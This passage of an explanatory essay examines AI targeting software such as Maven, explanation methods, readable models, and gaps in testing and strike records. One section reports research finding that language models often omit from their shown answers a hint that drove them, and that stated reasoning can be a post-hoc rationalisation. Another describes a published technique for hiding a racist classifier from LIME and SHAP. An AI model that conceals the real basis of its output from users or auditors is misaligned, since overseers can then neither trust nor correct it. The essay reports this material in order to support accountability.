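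Questioning people doesn't guarantee accountability either. Said found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike.

Comparing a human with a model is also slightly artificial, because decision-support systems combine the two. This could make a strike easier to investigate than the one in Kabul. Manson told Hendrix she had heard this argument from people, since such systems tag every piece of data and investigators could trace it. That depends on whether the military keeps the records and lets investigators see them. Without them, a strike could be harder to investigate than one based on human judgement alone. If the team in Kabul had simply accepted a software flag on the white Corolla, Said's witnesses could have told him that they clicked "accept", but not why the software had chosen that car.

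## Whether explanation methods can show why a model flagged a target

If software had flagged the white Corolla in Kabul, the investigator would have wanted to know what about the car made the model flag it. Computer scientists have developed several ways to answer such questions. Most add an explanation to a model that nobody can read, but another option is to build a model that people can read.

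### What each method would show an officer

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest kind of saliency map. Software calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the most influential pixels. Suppose a detector has labelled something on a roof as a "launcher". If the map highlights a long dark shape, an officer may recognise it as a water pipe. If it highlights the snow around the shape, the model is probably relying on the background.

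A saliency map highlights the pixels that influenced a model's output, but it doesn't show what the model did with them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a dog photograph for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute".

Feature attribution gives each feature a share of a suspicion score. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, make many altered copies of a person's record, run them through the model and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. An officer might then see "suspect contact +45, phone change +35".

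A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would reverse the output. Rudin's example is a rejected loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. An officer might learn that a man would have stayed below the threshold if he had kept the same phone. A counterfactual is probably the most useful kind of explanation for a quick check, because it identifies a fact the officer can ask someone about.

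A readable model needs no separate explanation. One of Rudin's examples uses three rules to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. An officer with a model like this could see every rule that led to a flag and what the model ignored.

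### Dividing up a suspicion score

Suppose a model gives a man a score of 90 because he changed phones and has been in contact with a suspect. The officer wants to know how much each fact contributed. An engineer runs the model on every combination:

| What the record shows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Phone change only | 30 |
| Suspect contact only | 40 |
| Both | 90 |

The phone change adds 20 points if it comes first, but 50 if the contact is already there. SHAP deals with this by approximating the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. We add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and take the average rise in the score when a given feature arrives. In symbols, the share of feature i is

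φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a group of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the model's score when only those features are present. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The factorial term is the fraction of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

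With two features there are only two orders, so each counts for half:

- Phone change: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 40) = 35
- Suspect contact: ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 45

The shares of 35 and 45, plus the starting score of 10, add up to 90. But the man may have lost his phone when a bomb hit his house, and the suspect may be his cousin. Neither share would change, because the formula uses only the model's scores. The shares divide the score correctly but don't show whether phones and contacts are good evidence of membership.

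The shares also hide how the model combined the facts. Separately, the two facts add 20 and 30 points, but together they add 80, so the model gives 30 extra points for the combination. The formula splits those extra points equally, which produces the shares "+35, +45". The officer should ask whether a man who changes phones and knows a suspect deserves the extra points, but the shares don't show that the model added them.

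Someone also has to decide what "without a phone change" means, because SHAP fills in the missing value from a comparison group. If the engineer picks displaced people who have all changed phones but have no suspect contacts, the starting score becomes 30, the phone change gets 0 points and the contact gets 60, even though the man, the model and the score of 90 are the same as before.

Counterfactuals can mislead in a similar way. If the threshold is 50, removing either fact would clear the man, since his score would drop to 40 or 30. An officer who sees only the counterfactual about the phone might not think to ask about the cousin.

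Real models have many more features. The Skynet slides describe 80 per phone, which makes about a million billion billion combinations, so software has to estimate the shares from a small sample of them.

### How well the explanations have done in tests

The best-known tests of explanation methods date from 2018 to 2020 and used photographs, court records and product reviews. They are old for this field, but they revealed problems that better software doesn't automatically fix.

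Adebayo and colleagues took trained image-recognition networks and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer. By the end, the networks had lost everything they had learned, so any explanation of it should have changed completely. The simplest saliency maps did change, as did those from a method called GradCAM. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. An officer shown such a map of a truck would probably find the neat outline convincing, even if it had nothing to do with the model.

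Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

These failures depended partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, because a map can change with the model and still explain it poorly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reported that the maps of an image classifier built to be interpretable changed a great deal when its weights were randomised. That is encouraging for detectors designed this way, but it doesn't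 help with the ones already in use.

Feature attribution can be deliberately fooled. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a program that classified 6,172 defendants in Florida by race alone, then hid this from both methods. LIME and SHAP work by altering records, and the altered records don't look like those of real people. A second program, trained to recognise the altered records, sent them to a harmless classifier and sent real defendants to the racist one, so the explanations made the whole system look harmless.

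The trick requires someone who wants to deceive the inspector, and no public evidence suggests that a maker of targeting software has tried it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against it. But the underlying problem exists even without deception. If a tool changes features independently, it may have the model score a man who made no calls yet spoke to 12 suspects by phone. The score for such an impossible case is poor evidence of how the model treats real people.

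Even an accurate explanation may not improve the decision. In experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Workers who saw the AI's advice and confidence score got 89 per cent right. Those who also saw the words the AI had based its advice on got 88 per cent right, not a significant difference.

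The explanations made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the same happened with questions from a law school entrance exam. So explanations mostly made people agree with the AI, which could add to automation bias in a targeting cell. With book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes unaided.

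The researchers also tried showing the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. Workers became less likely to follow its doubtful advice, though their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. A targeting display could likewise show the best evidence that a building is civilian. But the workers learned after every review whether they had been right, which officers seldom do.

### Justifications written by language models

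A language model can explain a recommendation in plain English. *Stop Saying "AI"* notes that vendors advertise such models for drafting reports and "narrative explanations". It also describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform for combining sensor data, whose users can reportedly type in a question to clarify an output. But if an image detector flagged a roof, a language model that explains the flag is a separate program from the detector. It can read the file on the building, but the file doesn't contain the detector's reasons.

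When a language model both recommends a target and explains why, researchers can test whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the recommendation. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer through these steps. If the prompt affects the answer directly, the steps may look plausible without representing the computation that produced the answer.

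A common test of a model's explanations is to put a hint in the prompt, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether it mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where the hint influenced the answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but left it out of the answer shown to the user. In another 11.8 per cent, it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in two-thirds of these cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also read the thinking, which is a good reason for a military to store both.

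Those percentages may not apply to other models or tasks. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that the measured rate depends on which program judges whether a model acknowledged a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason step by step are substantially more faithful than others, although the cited study used only one kind of hint. Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that earlier tests showed the opposite.

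*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also describes findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs those steps to get the answer. On an easy question, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing out reasoning. A target file that already labels a building "military storage" may make the question look easy. The model could recommend a strike because of the label and then cite two trucks and a fence as its reasons. A lawyer could confirm that the trucks and the fence exist without realising that the model would have recommended the strike without them.

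The military could check for this. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factor that was decisive according to the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. Here, an engineer would delete the trucks from the file and run the model again. If it still recommended the strike, the trucks weren't decisive. The engineer could then delete the label to see whether that changes the recommendation.

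A machine-drafted justification can still be useful as an argument, because a lawyer can check its facts and decide whether they would justify an attack. But an investigator shouldn't treat it as evidence of why the software picked the target, especially if staff requested the draft after they had approved the strike.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should stop trying to explain black-box models used for high-stakes decisions and instead build models people can understand. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

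An explanation can also match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The imitation used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of using it too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not have used race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so an imitation that uses race can match a model's predictions fairly well even if the model doesn't use it.

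She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but the three rules described above had similar error rates on the same Florida data. The extra factors also increase the chance of typing errors. If each entry independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, only about 27 per cent of forms with 130 entries will be free of errors.

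Rudin's argument applies to some targeting software better than to others. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) distinguishes noisy problems, where cases with the same data can have different outcomes, from tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language. But for most noisy data in tables, many different models are about equally accurate, and some of them are simple. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image recognition too, but replacing a detector with a page of rules isn't realistic.

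Phone records are much closer to the noisy tables Rudin describes, since a courier's may be identical to a lorry driver's. Her argument is therefore strongest for suspicion scores, where officers have no picture to check. The National Security Agency's random forest did far better than an average of the known couriers' features, but this doesn't refute her argument, because such an average is much cruder than the short, optimised models she recommends. There were also only seven known couriers, which gave any method little data to learn from.

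*Falling Trees* (2026) develops readable decision trees for ranking cases by risk, and builds on research into sets of almost equally accurate models. An agency could also use such a set to identify doubtful cases. If half of the models flag a man and half don't, whether he is flagged depends on which model the developers happened to choose.

A readable model could still be wrong, but people who know the area would have a better chance of noticing. An officer in Gaza who saw the rule "moved house twice since October: +20" could object that it describes most of the population. Rudin had a similar experience when she helped predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. On the same data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

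A model can be readable to the officers who use it and remain secret from everyone else, so making it readable doesn't have to help militants learn its rules and evade them. Rudin answers a civilian version of this concern by saying that a good rating should reward real improvement, so that people who raise their credit score become better borrowers. That answer doesn't work in war, because militants can stop changing phones to avoid being flagged without giving up fighting.

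Rudin proposes a rule against deploying a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker alternative would only require developers to report how accurate the readable models were. A military could adopt either rule without publishing anything. Under the weaker rule, commanders could at least see how much accuracy, if any, they gained by using the black box.

### Reliability without an explanation

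Others hold that a tool can earn trust by working, even if nobody can explain it. They usually compare it to medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Nathan Gabriel Wood of Hamburg University of Technology makes a similar case for military AI. He argues that we could reasonably call an opaque system capable and reliable if it worked as intended in a great many different conditions. We trust other people on the same basis, without seeing into their minds. He adds that a system that gives no explanations may deserve more trust than one whose explanations are sometimes wrong, because its users know they have to judge for themselves.

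This is a good argument when the tests resemble the conditions of use and somebody records the results. Aspirin works much the same way in the next patient, but a neural network may not work in the next hospital. Rudin cites one that relied partly on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine, not the illness. Tests in the original hospital could have made such a network look reliable. Realistic battlefield tests are hard to arrange, and an army may never learn whom it killed, whereas doctors usually find out whether a patient recovered.

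Besides testing, Wood wants the people who use opaque systems to act as handlers, as soldiers do with combat dogs. A handler can't explain everything a dog does, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. AI handlers would therefore take part in the system's training, see its mistakes and try to trick it. They would go with it on deployment, help to repair it afterwards, and take responsibility for what it does.

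The analogy has limits, some of which Wood himself points out. A network can spread one system's error across many weapons, and an enemy can poison the training data. An AI's mistake is also more likely than a dog's to indicate a general fault. He concludes that AI needs closer supervision than dogs do.

His conditions would be hard to meet with current systems. The Maven Smart System has more than 25,000 accounts, and contractors build much of the AI, so few users can have watched its training. Developers also keep changing the models. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) acknowledges that retraining every few weeks or months may leave no time for a full review before the next version arrives. A handler's instincts about one version may be wrong for the next.

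The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. A dog handler sees when the dog bites the wrong person, but an officer who approves a name from a list may never learn that the man was a lorry driver. The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" was familiar with Maven, but without reliable reports of its mistakes, neither he nor his commander could tell whether his trust in it was justified. If the army also held him responsible for the results, he would be answerable for errors he had no way to see.

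Wood and Rebera put more weight on the commander's decision to use an opaque system at all. They recommend that commanders avoid such systems by default. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and would allow an opaque system when a commander would otherwise run out of it. Even then, the commander should first check whether a predictable system or a human subordinate could do the work. A commander who lacks a minimal understanding of the system should not use it.

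One proposal is to imagine a meter of mental energy that runs from 100 to 0. Anyone who delegates tasks to an opaque system should be close to 0 at the end of the day, or else they delegated too much. This is a strange goal for someone approving attacks, because it leaves no reserve for a surprise, and they would be exhausted when making decisions near the end of the day. It is also unclear how commanders would know their reading, since fatigue impairs the judgement needed to assess it.

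The approach makes most sense for a task such as shooting down incoming missiles, an example from Wood and Rebera. The threat is narrow, people may be too slow to respond, and the crew usually finds out quickly whether the interception worked. The approach also works when a reviewer can see the mistake. In another of their examples, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard who looks at the video sees that he has no weapon. A reviewer can't check a suspicion score based on phone records in this way.

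Their default is even harder to apply when the institution has already decided to use the system. The staff who prepared the first strikes on Iran with Maven had only a few days. An officer who doubted the system could have objected, but the staff would have missed the deadline without it.

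## Why testing and record-keeping leave auditors little to examine

An army can measure how often its targeting software is wrong even if it can't explain how the software works. This requires recording what the software recommended, finding out whom the strike hit, and comparing the results with those of strikes planned without the software. The few American cases that have become public suggest that investigators often lack the records to do this.

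### What an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether software led to a strike on the wrong person. The table lists seven records that would help.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether earlier tests covered the program in use that day | Developers update models often and may not keep old ones |
| Inputs | Whether the program had a recent image or an old file | Armed forces classify them or don't store them |
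| Output | What the program recommended, and with what score | A map symbol or summary may replace the original |
| Threshold | How many wrong flags the staff chose to accept | The number may be in a settings file, not the strike record |
| Human action | What the reviewer opened, and for how long | The software may log only the click on "accept" |
| Outcome | Who died, and who they were | Attackers seldom visit the place, and may classify what they learn |
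| Comparison group | Whether similar strikes without the software went better | Nobody may have marked which strikes used it |

An engineer who has the model version, inputs and threshold can rerun the program, and the outcome of the strike shows whether its recommendation was right. But one mistake doesn't prove that the software makes targeting worse, because human analysts make mistakes too. To find out whether it does, an auditor needs to compare many strikes planned with the software to many planned without it.

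Even an auditor with clearance can't examine information the government never had. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, describes this problem at the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from Silicon Valley for the Pentagon. In 2021 the unit asked contractors to fill in worksheets about how they tested and protected their models. A year later it found that they tended to leave out sensitive information, and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers, so it depended on the contractors to monitor themselves. The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

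Frequent updates can also leave auditors without the model they need to examine. If a contractor replaced a model in March, an auditor who arrives in September needs the old version to examine a strike from February. A model is a large file that costs little to store, but someone has to require that old versions be kept and record which version was running where.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

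On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack in Jordan that had killed three American troops. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, heard the noise and stepped outside his home in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. A missile hit a parked car a few metres away and killed him. His brother Anmar, a nurse, had to identify the remains that rescuers found by flashlight, and the family needed two days to gather the rest.

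Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to identify the targets. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, no American official had previously said publicly that AI played a part in specific strikes.

The military admitted the death in stages. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), from a joint investigation with Airwars, reports that in late 2024 the military thought it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians. The family then received a two-line letter of condolence, dated 29 January 2025 and signed by an Air Force general. It contained no explanation of how al-Rawi had died and no explicit acceptance of responsibility. In July 2025 the Pentagon confirmed the death of one adult man. Anmar says that the United States paid the family nothing.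 The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to their house.

When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and there was "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

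The second statement makes the first nearly worthless, because if the records can't show whether a strike used AI, finding no sign of AI in them isn't evidence that it played no part. Moore's figure also matches the total for that night. If she was describing all of the targets, they included the car in al-Qaim.

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that Central Command's answer implies that it doesn't record its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike. She may be right, but Maven may also have kept a record that the people who investigated the death couldn't see or match to the strike. If so, an inspector with more access could still find it.

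Central Command added that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in their estimate of civilian harm. That could be true, since the car may have been a legitimate target that the software identified correctly, and al-Rawi may have died because nobody saw him come outside. But the investigation couldn't establish whether staff had used the software, so it couldn't have examined how the software affected them. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found no examination of the technology behind the choice of target.

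### The Barisha strike

Maven's part in the 2019 Barisha raid stayed secret for about seven years. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the survivor, a labourer called Barakat. He and two friends were driving home from an olive press, about 300 metres from the compound where American special forces were attacking the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

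Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle nearby, and the ground commander called in the helicopters. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand, and his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

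Maven's role became public only with Katrina Manson's 2026 book. When Barakat made his claim, he had no reason to ask what label the software had given the vehicle, how high the score was, or whether the commander had any other information about it.

The public account doesn't show that Maven made a mistake, since the vehicle it detected was there. A commander with troops on the ground might have attacked any vehicle so close to the raid, including one that a person had spotted. To judge Maven's effect, an investigator would need its output and a record of what the commander knew when he gave the order.

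### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also compared civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Maven should have had an advantage there, because its developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts in the table. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

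| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore explains about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so came from a higher average number of deaths per strike, which a few very deadly attacks could explain.

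The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, is also weak evidence. With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in four.

The bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened this rule and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The change came before December 2017, so some strikes in the "before" column took place under the looser rules.

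Strike numbers under successive presidents also suggest that policy mattered more than software. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* gives 48 strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Donald Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden even though Maven kept growing. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises an investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which also linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes.

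One strike from the period after Maven arrived can be explained without software. On 1 April 2018, Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam got a lift in a pickup near the town of El Buur. An American task force watching the pickup on live video logged each "adult male" who got in or out. It mistook the mother and child for a man and killed them both. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the task force was operating under the loosened rules and that a Pentagon inquiry found it had followed standard procedures.

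The same strike shows how unreliable official outcome data can be. US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and it took a year to admit the two civilian deaths (The Intercept, 2019). An auditor who relied on the command's figures in 2018 would have counted the strike as a success.

Independent counts have weaknesses too. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The source therefore changed partway through the period after Maven arrived, which could affect how many deaths Airwars recorded.

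Shabibi acknowledges most of this and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used it. Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but the comparison can't separate Maven's effect from that of the rules. The comparison is still evidence against any claim that Maven visibly reduced civilian deaths in Somalia.

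### The claim that AI protects civilians

Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, and it could plausibly help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The tool always checks the global no-strike list, and because that list can be out of date, users can add other sources such as phone locations or recent videos. AI can also search documents that staff would not have time to read, such as aid workers' reports.

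Lauren Spink, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a charity that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks such tools could help. She also sees a tension between AI's speed and the need to study who lives near a target. The user of Palantir's tool sets the width of the circle and chooses which lists to search and how many checks to make. With a small circle and an old list, the tool could show no concerns even if the target were beside a full school. An auditor would therefore need the settings for each strike, as well as a note that staff had used the tool.

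The claim that AI protects civilians could also mean either that fewer civilians die per strike or that fewer die overall. If software cut civilian deaths from 0.5 to 0.3 per strike, but the army then carried out 300 strikes instead of 100, total deaths would rise from 50 to 90. Palantir could truthfully say that strikes had become safer while Airwars truthfully reported that more civilians had died.

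To find out which is happening, an auditor would need to compare strikes made with and without the software, under the same rules and against similar targets. Suppose civilians come to harm in 20 per cent of strikes without it and 10 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, the auditor would need about 200 strikes of each kind. Detecting an improvement from 20 to 15 per cent with the same probability would take about 900 of each. The Somalia comparison has 217 strikes altogether, but American forces hit more than 12,000 targets in the first weeks of the war with Iran, so the military may have enough cases if it recorded how it used the software in each one.

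Commanders may use the software mostly for difficult targets, which would make it look worse than it is. The military could avoid this bias by giving a new tool to different units on randomly chosen dates and comparing them with units still waiting for it. It could also run the tool on stored data from old strikes, including some known to have killed civilians, and count its warnings and false alarms. It would need to record cancelled strikes as well, because a tool that protects civilians does so partly by stopping attacks.

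None of this works without reliable information about outcomes. The Pentagon can sometimes establish what happened, at least when Congress requires it to. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official review, first leaked to the press, in which the U.S. accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. But an audit also needs the outcomes of ordinary strikes that kill one or two people and get little attention.

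### Testing before deployment

Developers can answer some of these questions before a war. They run the software on cases that weren't in its training data and whose answers they already know, then count the errors. The result holds only as long as the real cases resemble the test cases.

Test images go out of date as enemy equipment changes. Crews weld cages to their tanks to protect them from drones, so photographs of tanks without cages become a poor test. A test set also becomes less reliable the more it is used. If developers try 50 versions of a model on the same 1,000 images and keep the best, they have partly chosen the version that happens to suit those images.

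Targeting software needs to be evaluated again after an update, even if its overall score improves. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 920. The new version may have corrected 60 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. If most of those 40 are schools that it now labels as barracks, the update has made it more dangerous. It may also be unclear whether an earlier legal review still applies.

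Testing every update thoroughly takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that a model mislabels fewer than 1 per cent of schools, developers need to test it on about 300 schools it hasn't seen, and it has to label all of them correctly. If a targeting system has four components and each changes once a month, the developers would have to repeat some version of this test 48 times a year.

Components that work separately can also fail when combined. Toh and Ayoub describe a US Navy exercise off California in which one company's drone boats ran software from another, Anduril. The Navy struggled to coordinate and steer the boats, and halted operations for safety reasons. Anduril said it later fixed the problem.

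A test can also measure the wrong thing. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* describes this as an old problem with computerised weapons, which can meet a specification that doesn't suit the world in which people use them. She argues that claims of accuracy confuse hitting a chosen target with choosing a legitimate one. A detector could pass its test by finding 95 per cent of the men in a village, but the result wouldn't show that it could tell which of them were fighters.

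Some of Maven's testing took place during a real war in Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there, which may have been true for the Americans but wasn't for Somalis. Field use is probably the most realistic test available, but it only works if someone records the errors.

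The formal standard for testing weapons has also become vaguer. A 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons required tests to "ensure" that a system was robust enough to minimise failures such as unintended attacks on civilians. Since 2023 the tests have only had to "provide sufficient confidence" of this, and according to Toh and Ayoub the directive doesn't specify how much is sufficient.

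### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation office checks whether major weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop any work that the law didn't require. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 5. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the 89 GAO lists for May 2025.

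The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes this to several factors, so the loss of staff doesn't explain the whole drop. The reorganisation simplified some procedures, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

New software may be especially likely to escape this scrutiny. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of the programmes being fast-tracked into service. After the cuts, GAO asked whether Congress needed to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, and whether the office needed more secure rooms for classified work.

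Old test results also matter to auditors because they show what the military knew when it started using a system. The office relied on an outside body, the Institute for Defense Analyses, for analysis and for storing digital test data. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the Pentagon ended all of the institute's tasks for the office. GAO's 2026 report again describes the institute as providing support, but raises the question of whether the Pentagon should have its own store of test data.

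These figures cover weapons in general and don't show how much the office tested Maven before or after the cuts. Poor testing can be expensive even when no one dies. Before the cuts, the Army spent about $1.5 billion on Microsoft's augmented reality headset, and most soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment. The Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had never defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it.

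### Records that would make an audit possible

The simplest remedy is a field in every strike record that shows whether staff used AI. With it, officials could have answered the question about al-Rawi in seconds, and the strikes marked "no" would provide a comparison group. But every American combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, so the answer may soon be "yes" for almost every strike. To remain useful, the field would have to record which program contributed, its version and threshold, and whether the program found the target, ranked it or checked for civilians nearby. Software could fill in most of this.

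The HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would require records of target selection that people could review after an attack, and a new review when a system's AI changed significantly. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes the bill as covering autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. The bill might not cover programs that only recommend targets, such as Maven.

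Investigators also need to know that nobody changed a record after a strike went wrong. Software can seal a log by computing a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash before it. If someone later edits an entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do those after it. Each day the military could send the latest hash to an inspector outside the chain of command. The hash reveals nothing about the targets, but the inspector could later use it to detect any change to the earlier entries. Sealing wouldn't show that an entry was true to begin with, or that staff had logged everything.

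Labeling machine-made intelligence would help keep track of where it came from. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already has a standard label, which its former director said it created because it used AI so routinely. The label has to stay attached whenever the intelligence moves from one program to another. It should also show what the machine did, since a translated phone call and a guess about who lives in a building need different checks.

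*Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, calls for every review after a strike to disclose the algorithm's role. It also calls for independent investigators with binding access to the evidence, as in aviation. After a plane crash, investigators examine the flight recorders to try to prevent another accident, while courts deal separately with blame. A similar team could have taken Maven's logs from the night al-Rawi died, questioned the analysts and warned other commands about any fault it found. Toh and Ayoub argue that without an independent process for errors involving AI, the military risks repeating them.

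Aviation is an imperfect model because a crash is hard to hide, and airlines want to know its cause because passengers avoid unsafe planes. An army may have less interest in discovering that it killed the wrong person, and the evidence may be in enemy-held territory. Officers might speak more openly if investigators promised not to use their statements against them, but such a promise could obstruct a prosecution if the strike was a war crime. The military could protect the interviews while keeping the original logs available to prosecutors.

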